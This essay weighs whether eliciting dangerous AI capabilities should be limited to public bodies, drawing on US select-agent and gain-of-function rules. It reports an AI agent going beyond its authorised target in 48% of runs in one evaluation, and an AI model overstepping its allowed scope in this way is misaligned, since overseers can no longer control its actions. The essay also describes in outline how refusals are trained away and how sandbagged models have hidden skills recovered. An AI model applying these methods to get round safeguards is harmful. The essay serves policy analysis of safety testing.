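# Should the deliberate elicitation of dangerous AI capabilities be confined to public institutions?

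## What it means to elicit a dangerous capability, and who might be allowed to

Elicitation, in the testing of artificial intelligence, means deliberately drawing out the most that a model can do. Testers use it to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into a computer network or cause other grave harm. They need it because the public version of a model often doesn't show what the model can do. If a chatbot declines to discuss anthrax, a tester who only asks directly cannot tell whether it lacks useful information or was trained to withhold it.

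The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, do most of this testing on their own products. A few government institutes do some of it with the companies' consent. Because a successful test can leave dangerous material behind, some people want to confine the work to public bodies, or at least to approved ones. The strength of their case depends a good deal on which kind of elicitation they mean.

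### From a better prompt to a retrained model

The mildest methods don't change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several: prompts that push the model to plan or to split up a task, tools such as a command line or internet access, picking the best of many answers, and setups in which several copies of the model criticise each other. Testers can also put the model inside an "agent scaffold", a program that feeds its output back to it so that it can work through a long task in steps. According to AISI, such methods can still improve performance about as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training.

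*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type in CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking problems. Another team then gave the same model a better scaffold, without retraining it, and it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Anyone who had relied on the first figure would have underestimated the model's success rate by a factor of fourteen.

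Safeguards-off testing goes further by removing the model's protections. Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and they also run classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. A company can simply switch off its own classifier. The refusals are trained into the model's weights, so removing them usually takes more training, unless the company has kept a "helpful-only" version that never learned to refuse. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, call this the pre-mitigation model. They point out that a company that trains for helpfulness and refusal at the same time never produces such a version along the way, and has to make one specially for the test.

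In the strongest form of elicitation, testers train the model for the harmful task itself. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They tested gpt-oss, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. Before its release, they wanted to know how dangerous a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars could make it. They first rewarded the model in training for complying with unsafe prompts, which reduced its refusals to nearly zero while preserving its general scientific ability. They then trained it on biology with a web browser, using expert datasets and laboratory protocols in which gpt-oss had to find errors that another model had inserted.

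The results were mixed. On a test of long written answers about biological threats, the public version scored zero because it refused, while the retrained version scored above the human experts. The retrained version still fell short of the experts at debugging protocols, even after training on data aimed at that weakness. Overall it did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had already placed below its "High" risk threshold, and OpenAI released gpt-oss partly for that reason.

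The experiment also shows where revealing an ability shades into creating one. Removing refusals reveals abilities the model already had. The biology training also added skill, and Wallace and colleagues attribute the higher scores partly to the missing refusals and partly to greater biological skill. The two effects are hard to separate because the same technique can produce both. *The Elicitation Game* tested ways of eliciting a skill from models trained to show it only when the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, can recover a hidden ability of this sort from a small number of correct examples, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). So few examples could hardly have taught the ability, so it was almost certainly there already. After a long training run on thousands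 of curated examples, testers can no longer be sure how much of the ability was there before.

A model can be more dangerous than another without being more capable. The helpful-only version of a model, which is not trained to refuse harmful requests, has no more knowledge than the public version, but it would be much more useful to a thief. A law against adding dangerous capability would therefore not cover the removal of refusals, but a law against making dangerous models would.

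Testers go to such lengths because a failed attempt to elicit a dangerous capability proves little about whether the model has it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement from an international meeting of researchers, acknowledges that the harm testers produce is only a lower bound on what the model could do. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test for misuse is therefore only as good as the testers' lead over the attackers they worry about. Good prompting may be enough to test what an amateur could do with a model, but to test what a hostile state could do, testers would have to try nearly everything a state would try.

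### What a test leaves behind

The written output is the most obvious hazard. If a model correctly explains how to get past a difficult step in growing a pathogen, anyone with the transcript has that explanation too. An altered model is worse, since it can keep answering new questions for whoever has it. Wallace and colleagues withheld their retrained weights partly for that reason, and described the training only in outline.

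Knowledge of elicitation methods is harder to restrict. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of a four-word instruction, "think step by step", which researchers found made a model much better at many tasks. The instruction was useful to testers, and developers later built it into the standing instructions of some reasoning models. A good elicitation technique is therefore also a way to make a model stronger. A numerical test of a dangerous skill also gives anyone trying to build that skill a way to measure progress.

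During a test, an AI agent with tools and a hard task may also go outside the area that the testers set for it. OpenAI built an evaluation of this tendency after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its GPT-5.6 Sol, run without the safeguards used in the public product, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time. The newer GPT-6 Astra never did. Despite this large improvement, testers will keep meeting new models whose behaviour they do not yet know.

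People who favour testing, as well as people who doubt it, argue that evaluations can themselves spread dangerous knowledge. In *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, Smith, Rose and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, explain that to test whether a tool can perform some step in making a bioweapon, someone has to work out how to perform that step and write it down. Their paper covers specialised biological software, and it recommends starting with the scientific literature and expert interviews, and building a test only if those leave the question open.

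The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has the same worry. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information from biology evaluations by how widely it should be shared. Broad findings can go to the public. Detailed threat models and in-depth methods should stay among trusted experts and agencies. Specific weaknesses of a model, and the data that made it better at a biological task, should go only to those who must act on them. The Forum's experts disagreed about whether to publish elicitation techniques, and many wanted to so that others could check the results. Neither the Forum nor Smith and colleagues report a case in which someone learned a harmful technique from an evaluation. This could plausibly happen, but nobody seems to know how often it does.

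### Who does the work now

Before release, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability against its own "Critical" threshold, which a model reaches if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Meta ran public and private tests of dual-use chemical and biological skills on its Code World Model, recorded in *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). Companies also use outside evaluators. SecureBio, a nonprofit, ran its virology and molecular biology tests on the retrained gpt-oss, and major AI firms already use *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological skills in AI agents, before release. Government evaluators include Britain's AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. In May 2026, four experts at AISI were trying to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax, as The Star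 reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information about it and not much time.

### Four possible rules

The simplest option is to have no special rule. Companies, universities and anyone else could then elicit any dangerous capability, subject to the ordinary law on weapons, hacking and negligence.

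An accredited-only rule would let any organization, public or private, elicit dangerous capabilities once an authority had approved and inspected it. Companies and nonprofits such as SecureBio could qualify. The rule's effect would depend largely on how demanding the inspection was.

A state could also leave the work with the companies but supervise it and require security clearances for the staff. The US National Security Agency is considering clearances for sensitive cryptography work, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

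A government-only rule is the strictest. Only state bodies could carry out deliberate elicitation in a named field, such as biology or code-breaking.

A restriction on who may elicit dangerous capabilities could apply to some methods and not others. Nobody could enforce a rule that only governments may use clever prompting, because every chatbot user does it to some degree. A similar rule for training models to carry out biological attacks would cover few organisations and be much easier to enforce.

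### The argument for confinement

1. Elicitation produces transcripts, altered models and methods that could do grave harm if they got out.
2. A company that tests its own model profits from a reassuring result.
3. Company security is too weak to keep this material from a capable thief.
4. The public bears the risk, so those who run it should answer to the public.
5. A realistic test may need secret information, or legal permission, that only the state can supply.
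6. Therefore deliberate elicitation belongs in public institutions.

There is good evidence for the conflict of interest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies. None scored more than 25% for having outsiders vet its test protocols, or more than 50% for having outsiders repeat its tests. Five scored zero for showing that their elicitation matched what real attackers might attempt. These scores give little sign that the industry invites outside checks, though they rate written policies, and a company might do better in practice.

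The conflict of interest is a reason to require independence, but a body can be independent without belonging to the state. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) likens companies that evaluate their own AI to companies that audit their own accounts. The comparison is fair, but in most countries private accountants audit company accounts, so it fits a rule that allows only accredited bodies better than one that allows only government bodies.

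Security is a more serious matter. Barnett and Thiergart reported in 2024 that experts believed determined states could steal frontier models' weights. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, by the independent evaluator METR, adds that merely storing a powerful model creates a risk of theft, and that employees could misuse it long before any customer sees it. METR compares this with research on dangerous pathogens and with nuclear technology, where the law requires strong security well before a product is used. Companies have since tightened security. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and monitoring of everything the model does, but such a list cannot establish whether these measures would stop a hostile intelligence service.

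The state also has special access. Uplift studies measure how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. For weapons work, such a study might break national security law or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Researchers therefore use harmless substitutes, such as making a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria, and have to guess how far the results apply to weapons. Much of the relevant data is also classified. A state laboratory could supply some of the missing evidence, but company staff with security clearances might be able to supply much of it too, and a state is still bound by its treaties whatever its domestic law permits.

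The argument from public accountability conflicts with the argument from state secrets. METR wants independent experts to scrutinise what companies do, and objects to closed-door testing by a few select organisations. A classified government laboratory would be doing that kind of closed-door testing. It might answer to ministers and a parliamentary committee, which is worth having, but the public would learn less about its tests than it now learns about companies' tests from their own reports.

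Even if companies protect dangerous material poorly, confining elicitation to public institutions helps only if those institutions protect it better. The list leaves out this premise, which is the larger gap in the argument.

### The argument against

1. Developers need the results of elicitation to build safeguards and to check that they work.
2. Few people in government can do the work well.
3. Elicitation also uncovers weaknesses that defenders can repair, and fewer searchers will find fewer of them.
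4. A state that alone holds the findings can conceal them or use them as weapons.
5. Confinement binds neither foreign rivals nor people who download open-weight models.
6. Therefore confinement would cost more safety than it bought.

Bowen and colleagues show why developers need the results. A developer who sees only the safeguarded model cannot distinguish three cases that call for different decisions. If the model is dangerous without its safeguards but reliably refuses with them, the developer might sell access to it over the internet but should not publish the weights. If it is dangerous and refuses only sometimes, the developer should strengthen the safeguards before releasing it in any form. If it readily agrees to harmful requests but has no real ability to help with them, the developer can release it with a warning that the next model will need better training.

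A supporter of confinement can reply that the state would run the tests and pass on the results. That could work for deciding whether to release a model, but it is harder to build safeguards without access to dangerous material. A developer who trains a classifier to catch dangerous answers needs examples of such answers, or something very close to them, and new ones whenever the model changes. The state would have to either send hazardous material to the companies, which would undo much of the confinement, or build the classifiers itself.

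The evidence on expertise is less one-sided. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* says that regulators rarely have the specialist knowledge to design evaluations. AISI is a large exception, and by its own account in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, it has built one of the world's biggest safety evaluation teams since November 2023. But former OpenAI and Google employees helped to staff that team. If a government-only rule stopped companies from practising elicitation, the state would have to train its own experts from scratch, and might not notice for some years that they had fallen behind.

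Industry figures and independent experts have argued that proposed American limits on code-breaking research would mean losing findings that help defenders, as Geller reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (2026). This objection is strong for cyber testing and fairly weak for biology. A software maker can usually fix a flaw that a tester finds, but if a tester finds that a model can explain how to make a pathogen spread more easily, there may be nothing to fix except the model, and vaccines take far longer than software updates. State secrecy makes the loss worse in cyber testing, because an agency that breaks into foreign computers has a reason to leave a flaw unfixed.

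Open-weight models limit how long confinement can be effective. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* puts them 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models and notes that developers cannot effectively safeguard them. An ability that one country confines to its state laboratories this year may be available next year to anyone with the skill to elicit it. A year's head start is still valuable if governments and companies use it to prepare. But a government-only rule would bar developers from running the test that Wallace and colleagues ran, including those who need it most because they are about to publish a model's weights and cannot recall them afterward. Their releases would have to wait for the state to run the test or go ahead without it.

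### Would one institute leak less than ten companies?

An example with invented numbers helps explain the missing premise about security. Suppose ten companies each hold the products of their own tests, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking them in any year. The chance that none leaks is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90.4%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 9.6%. Now suppose a single public institute holds all ten companies' material instead, and has a 3% chance of a leak that exposes everything.

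| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Expected number of companies' material exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten companies, 1% each | 9.6% | 0.1 |
| One institute, 3% | 3% | 0.3 |
| One institute, and the companies keep copies | 12.3% | about 0.4 |

Moving everything to the institute cuts the chance of a leak by more than two thirds but triples the expected amount exposed. Which figure matters more depends on what is stored. If the ten companies have all arrived at much the same method, a thief who gets one copy has nearly everything, so the chance of any leak is more important. If they hold ten different altered models, or details of ten sets of weaknesses, each further company's material adds to the harm, and the expected amount exposed is more important. The institute matches the companies on expected exposure only if its yearly chance of a leak is 1%, as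 low as a single company's, although it would be a far more attractive target.

It is generous to assume that leaks are independent, because ten companies that rely on the same supplier might all leak at once. Leaks would then be rarer and larger, but the expected amount would still be 0.1.

The last row is probably the most realistic. A government-only rule could stop companies from making altered models and transcripts, but companies would still hold the original weights, because they build the models and sell access to them. A state institute with its own copy of the weights would add another place to steal them from. A thief who took the weights from a company could remove the refusals, much as Wallace and colleagues did.

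## The select-agent rules for dangerous germs and toxins

US law already restricts who may keep germs and toxins that could kill large numbers of people. The Federal Select Agent Program licenses laboratories to hold the organisms that cause anthrax, plague and Ebola, along with poisons such as ricin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run it jointly. METR has roughly this kind of system in mind when it compares powerful AI models with dangerous pathogens. Companies, universities and army laboratories all hold select agents under this accredited-only rule, and all must let inspectors in.

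Congress built the system in two steps. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime for certain people to possess select agents, according to a later U.S. House of Representatives report. An act of June 2002 then required every holder to register. Earlier rules had covered only transfers, so a laboratory that kept anthrax but never shipped it did not have to tell anyone. In its findings, reprinted in the U.S. Code, Congress said that people with legitimate objectives should keep their access for clinical and research purposes, so it did not intend to drive out private researchers.

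### How a laboratory gets permission, and keeps it

The rules apply to a list of germs and toxins. Under the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, the health secretary decides what to list by considering how badly an agent harms people, how easily it spreads, and whether drugs or vaccines work against it. The secretary must review the list every two years, and agents move on and off it. According to the Federal Register (2024), the review that ended in December 2024 removed a mildew that attacks maize and three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and people.

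*Select Agents and Toxins*, in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), sets out the detailed rules. They cover listed organisms, genetically modified versions of them, and DNA or RNA that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. Small amounts of toxin fall outside most of the rules, so a researcher may hold up to 1 milligram of botulinum toxin or 1,000 milligrams of ricin without registering. The secretary can also exempt a weakened strain, but the rules apply again if someone restores its virulence.

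A laboratory that wants to hold a listed agent must describe its building, its staff and the work it plans. Inspectors visit before the laboratory receives a certificate. The certificate lasts at most three years and covers one site, named agents and named activities. A new room or a new research aim needs approval in advance. The laboratory must also appoint a Responsible Official, who works on site and has the authority to make sure everyone follows the rules.

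The people who work there need their own approval. Anyone who could get hold of an agent must have a legitimate need for it and pass an FBI check of criminal, immigration and national security databases, repeated at least every three years. The law excludes, among others, fugitives, users of illegal drugs, people who are in the country unlawfully, and anyone convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison. The Federal Select Agent Program granted 4,210 approvals in 2024 and refused 18 people, according to its annual report for that year. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully, and six had convictions. Nobody was refused because of links to terrorism.

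Since 2012, stricter rules have applied to the most dangerous agents, a group called Tier 1 that includes anthrax, Ebola and plague. The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) defines the group by the risk of deliberate misuse and the potential for mass casualties or devastating economic damage. A laboratory must itself assess whether a person is suitable before giving them access to a Tier 1 agent, and must keep assessing them afterwards, partly through reports from colleagues. At least three physical barriers must protect the agent. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, unless the barriers can delay an intruder until they do. The rules for smallpox are even stricter.

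Every registered laboratory writes a security plan for its own site and tests it in a drill at least once a year. It keeps an inventory of what is in long-term storage, with the source of each item and the name of whoever took it out or put it back. When a lead scientist arrives or leaves, staff must audit that scientist's stored collection. Inspectors may arrive without notice and copy any record. They made 196 inspections in 2024, and the Federal Select Agent Program aims to issue its final report on each one within 30 business days.

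A laboratory normally needs advance approval to send a sample elsewhere, and the recipient must be registered for that agent. The approval expires after 30 days. The recipient must confirm delivery within two business days and alert the regulators if the package is more than 48 hours late. A laboratory must report any theft, loss or release immediately, even if it has since found the missing vial. A release includes any accident that exposes a worker, such as a needlestick.

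Under the U.S. Code, a person who knowingly possesses a select agent without registration, or transfers one to someone they know is unregistered, faces up to five years in prison. A person in one of the excluded groups faces up to ten. Civil fines can reach $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation. The programme can also suspend or revoke a registration, which stops the work at once, but it did neither in 2024.

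A law that depends on a list can fail because of a clerical error. From 2005 until Congress fixed the mistake in 2019, the criminal provision cited the wrong section numbers in the regulations, and in 2018 a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a ricin charge as a result. The law also covers only the germs and toxins on the list. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) notes that, outside this programme, no overarching federal law on laboratory safety and security carries enforceable penalties.

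### Who holds the agents

At the end of 2024 the programme had 230 registered organisations.

| Type of organisation | Registered | Share | Access approvals held by staff | Approvals per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and colleges | 82 | 36% | 3,517 | 43 |
| State and local government | 66 | 29% | 972 | 15 |
| Companies | 39 | 17% | 1,221 | 31 |
| Federal government | 31 | 13% | 2,763 | 89 |
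| Private nonprofits | 12 | 5% | 752 | 63 |

A government-only rule would have excluded at least the 51 companies and nonprofits, plus every private university among the 82 academic registrants. Even at the highest level of containment, where staff work with agents such as Ebola, two universities and a private nonprofit were among the eight registrants. The other five were federal, so no company worked at that level.

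Government agencies and public universities are exempt from the background check on the organisation itself, and the criminal ban on excluded people does not apply to authorised federal activity. Both kinds of institution still need individual approval for their staff, and security plans and inspections for their laboratories.

Registered and unregistered laboratories together reported no thefts, nine losses and 273 releases in 2024. In one of the losses, the laboratory recovered the missing material. The other eight were record-keeping errors, such as a scientist using up a sample without updating the inventory. None of the releases made anyone ill.

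Unregistered laboratories, mainly hospital and diagnostic ones that found a select agent in a patient's sample, reported 190 of the 273 releases. Of the 945 people who received medical monitoring or treatment after the releases, 876 had been exposed at unregistered laboratories. Staff there often handle a sample on an open bench because they don't yet know what is in it. Staff at registered laboratories know which agents they hold and prepare for them, which probably explains much of the difference.

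The programme reports that work in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers since 2003 and no illness among the general public. This does not rule out non-fatal illness among workers, and a CDC review counted eleven infections among them between 2004 and 2010. That is still a good record for several thousand people handling these organisms.

### Are public laboratories safer?

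The best-known failures with select agents happened at federal laboratories, which makes it hard to assume that public institutions guard dangerous material better than companies do.

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. In 2010 the Justice Department closed the case, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, had acted alone. A 1997 record published in Rockwood's *The Anthrax Files* (2011) shows that Ivins had been the custodian of a flask of liquid anthrax labelled RMR-1029. Investigators traced the spores in the letters to that flask.

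Ivins killed himself in 2008, before any trial. The National Academies reviewed the scientific evidence, stressed that the link between the letters and the flask was hard to quantify, and concluded that the science alone could not settle where the spores came from. The FBI had also spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom it later cleared. But the evidence of the institute's poor controls doesn't depend on Ivins's guilt. According to an FBI (2006) memo, the institute had no procedure for signing anthrax samples in or out, and individual scientists decided who received their material.

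A records check like the one the FBI now runs would probably not have stopped a respected army scientist with no criminal convictions. The Tier 1 rules, which came eleven years after the anthrax letters, address that gap better because they require colleagues and managers to watch for signs of trouble in people who already have access.

The lapses of 2014 involved carelessness rather than malice. In June, CDC scientists in Atlanta used a chemical treatment that did not reliably kill anthrax, then passed the samples to laboratories not equipped to handle live bacteria. Around 80 staff may have been exposed, though none fell ill. It then emerged that a CDC influenza laboratory had sent out a sample of mild bird flu contaminated with the deadly H5N1 strain, and that senior officials had not heard about it for weeks. In July a government scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from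 the 1950s in a storage room near Washington. CDC closed the two laboratories involved in its accidents and temporarily stopped sending material out of its high-containment laboratories.

The largest failure came to light in May 2015, when a private laboratory in Maryland found live anthrax in a sample that was supposed to be dead. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah that irradiated spores to kill them and then supplied them to other laboratories for research and testing detectors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later counted 575 shipments of live anthrax from Dugway to 194 laboratories and contractors between 2004 and 2015.

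Dugway was registered throughout that time, so accreditation did not prevent the failure either. The regulations exempt dead organisms, so the transfer rules stopped applying once Dugway declared the spores dead. Its tests for surviving spores were too weak to show that some were still alive. Regulators tightened the exemption in January 2017. A laboratory must now have data showing that its killing method works, test the treated material for survivors, and send a signed certificate with every shipment. Its Responsible Official must investigate any failure.

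Dugway also bears on the earlier arithmetic about ten companies and one institute. A single supplier with a faulty method exposed 194 recipients. If each recipient had prepared its own dead spores, some would surely have made mistakes, but they would not all have made the same one for a decade.

Public bodies have also had problems more recently. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness*, released in October 2026, examined how federal agencies dispose of unneeded laboratory equipment. Between fiscal years 2022 and 2025, the agencies sold export-controlled equipment to apparent resellers, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Watchdog Report Requested by E&C Leaders Finds Disposal of High-Risk Laboratory Equipment*. The committee's chairman warned that the equipment might have reached hostile states or lone attackers.

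None of this shows that public laboratories are worse than private ones. Federal laboratories hold 30% of access approvals and do much of the most dangerous work, so they would account for a good share of accidents even if they were just as careful as private laboratories. Private institutions have failed too. In 2014 a dangerous soil bacterium escaped from a laboratory at Tulane University's primate centre in Louisiana and infected monkeys that were not part of the experiment. A fair comparison would need accident rates for each type of owner, adjusted for the work they do, but the annual report doesn't give them. Outsiders can't easily calculate these rates because federal law shields individual loss and release reports from freedom-of-information requests, although the law allows the programme to publish the statistics.

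My reading would be that ownership matters less than whether someone outside the laboratory checks its work.

### What the rules cost research

The best attempt to measure how much the rules hindered research is a 2010 study by Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*. They compared publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws with publications on a common bacterium that the rules didn't cover. After 2002, each million dollars of US research funding produced far fewer papers on the two select agents, a change they describe as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of research. Scientists also left select-agent research faster than they left research on the comparison bacterium.

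Much in the same study supports defenders of the rules. The number of papers and researchers rose after 2002, collaboration between institutions grew, and the work did not become concentrated in a few large centres. Biodefence funding also rose sharply after the anthrax letters, and some of it went to new buildings and to scientists new to the subject. Papers per dollar would probably have fallen somewhat even without the new rules, so the two- to fivefold figure is better read as an upper estimate of the rules' effect.

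Part of the programme's burden falls on organisations that need to change their registrations. By its own figures, it approved 960 such changes in 2024, about four for each organisation, and 551 of them altered the aims or details of a research project. One application it approved that year dated from 2019, though the applicant may have caused the delay. Registrations fell from 291 in 2015 to 230 in 2024, and approved transfers halved, from 463 to 231. Critics can take these declines as evidence that the rules drive laboratories away, but defenders can answer that the rules are partly meant to reduce the number of places storing agents such as anthrax, and that the three organisations that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents.

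Regulators have tried to limit the rules' harm to legitimate research. The 2010 executive order behind Tier 1 (reproduced by CustomsMobile) called for security measures that minimise such harm. The three *Brucella* species that regulators removed from the list in January 2025 had been the agents most often registered with CDC, so their removal should have spared many laboratories some work.

In AI, a fivefold rise in the cost of a test would hurt a small nonprofit such as SecureBio much more than it would hurt OpenAI. A rule that limited elicitation to accredited organizations and imposed high fixed costs could therefore leave most of the work to the companies whose conflict of interest was a reason for the rule.

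### What would inspectors count in AI testing?

A registered vial is easy to regulate because it has a physical location. Staff can lock it up, and if someone takes it, an audit should reveal that it is missing. A laboratory test can identify what it contains.

The closest equivalent in AI is a model with its safeguards off. A company could register each copy, keep it on named machines, and give access only to people who had passed a background check. It could seek approval before sending a copy to an outside evaluator, who would also have to register. But a thief could copy the model and leave the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Inspectors would have to examine access logs and network traffic instead, and a skilled intruder might alter the logs.

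Someone can also make a new model without safeguards from an ordinary one, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss. The select-agent rules address the biological version of this problem by regulating a weakened strain again once someone restores its virulence. That works tolerably well when few people have both the strain and the skill. But anyone can download an open-weight model, and the authorities would have no idea how many people had removed its safeguards.

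A test set, the questions and reference answers used to measure a dangerous skill, is harder to control than a model. It may fit in a small file, and a person who has worked with it remembers some of it. The select-agent rules offer little help because they control materials and leave most knowledge unregulated. They cover a DNA molecule that can produce a listed virus but not the same sequence printed in a journal. A rule on experiments comes closer to what AI would need.

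Transcripts would be hard to register because there are so many of them. An automated test can produce thousands of answers in a night, most of them useless or wrong, and nobody knows which ones are dangerous until an expert reads them. Inspectors could not keep up if every transcript had to be registered, but if only the dangerous ones did, someone would have to do the sensitive work of sorting them before any were registered.

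A certificate that names the permitted activities suits a laboratory whose projects last for years, but AI testers may change their prompts, tools and training methods several times a day and could not wait for approval each time. They would need a licence for a general kind of work, such as training a model on biological attack tasks within a secure facility, and inspectors would check afterwards what they had done.

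The staff checks, unannounced inspections and duty to report incidents would transfer to AI fairly easily, since they don't depend on counting anything. The lesson of Dugway would also transfer. If a rule exempted models with working safeguards, it should require evidence that the safeguards work, not just the developer's word.

The list of regulated agents is the hardest part of the select-agent rules to apply to AI. A scientist can usually identify anthrax without making it more dangerous, but a tester may not know whether a new model belongs on a list of dangerous models until someone has tried to elicit dangerous capabilities from it. Hospitals face a milder form of this problem, so the rules exempt diagnostic laboratories from registration. Once such a laboratory identifies an agent, it must report it, keep it secure, and generally destroy it or transfer it to a registered holder within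 seven days. A similar exemption for AI would let developers run a first round of tests and then hand over or delete whatever proved dangerous. It would also leave much of the deliberate elicitation outside the licensing system, at the stage when testers know least about what they are handling.

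## Oversight of gain-of-function research

The select-agent rules mainly govern who may hold a dangerous germ, and have much less bearing on which experiments the holder may run. In the United States, a separate and less settled set of rules covers gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that may make a germ more transmissible or harmful.

The argument over gain-of-function experiments began with two studies, published in 2012, in which separate teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. H5N1 sometimes infects people but doesn't spread easily between them. Supporters said the studies had identified mutations that health authorities should watch for in wild viruses. Critics replied that the teams had created a possible pandemic virus that might never have arisen in nature.

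### From a pause to a ban

In the autumn of 2014, a few months after the accidents with anthrax and bird flu at CDC, the government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. GAO reported in 2023 that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had identified 21 affected projects. During the pause, a federal advisory board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra review. It also wanted the government to consider ways to oversee that subset regardless of who funded it.

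A review framework at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) replaced the pause in December 2017. It was based on White House guidance and is usually called P3CO, short for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight". The framework applied to a germ only if someone had enhanced it and it was likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. Viruses found in nature were exempt, however dangerous, and so were surveillance and vaccine production.

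The agency considering a grant made the first decision. If it "reasonably anticipated" that the work would create, transfer or use such a germ, it sent the proposal to a review group from several disciplines within HHS. The group had eight criteria:

1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
2. The germ is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the risks.
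4. No safer method would answer the same question equally well.
5. The scientists and their institution can do the work safely and respond to accidents.
6. They will communicate the results responsibly.
7. The type of funding allows continuing oversight.
8. The research is ethically justifiable.

The group then made a recommendation, which the agency was free to reject.

By September 2022 only three proposals had gone through this full review. All three concerned influenza and came from one part of NIH, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. Two were bird flu projects from 2013 that the pause had interrupted, and both went ahead after review in 2018. The group judged the third acceptable with extra precautions, but NIH funded it only after a revision removed the enhanced germs.

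The number may be this small because such experiments are rare, because the prospect of review put scientists off proposing them, or because NIH referred too few. The review group could not check whether NIH had referred too few, because it saw only what an agency chose to send.

A new policy in May 2024 would bring more pathogen experiments under special review, though it was narrower than an earlier proposal, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The change was partly a response to COVID-19, which kills a small share of the people it infects and still devastated the world. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the New York Times that the advisory board therefore wanted to look beyond germs with a high fatality rate. Under the 2024 policy, scientists would assess their own experiments first, and those that might produce a more dangerous pandemic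 germ would go to a departmental review. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter rules, gave the policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He thought it was much clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed by how little the public would learn about the risky projects.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also called for an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research", and NIH suspended projects that June. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects were suspended, about half of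 them on tuberculosis. The replacement policy arrived on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

### The procedure since July 2026

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for an experiment that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

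1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules;
2. weakening immunity or vaccines against it;
3. making it resist treatment or escape detection;
4. making it more stable or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
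7. recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, can still receive federal money after review. A project's lead scientist decides whether it falls into either category and attests to the decision in writing. If the project might fall into one, a committee at the scientist's institution, with at least five qualified members and no conflicts of interest, helps analyse the risks and benefits. If the funder wants to support the proposal, a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks then go to a single national board, which should make its recommendation within 90 days. The funding agency makes the final decision.

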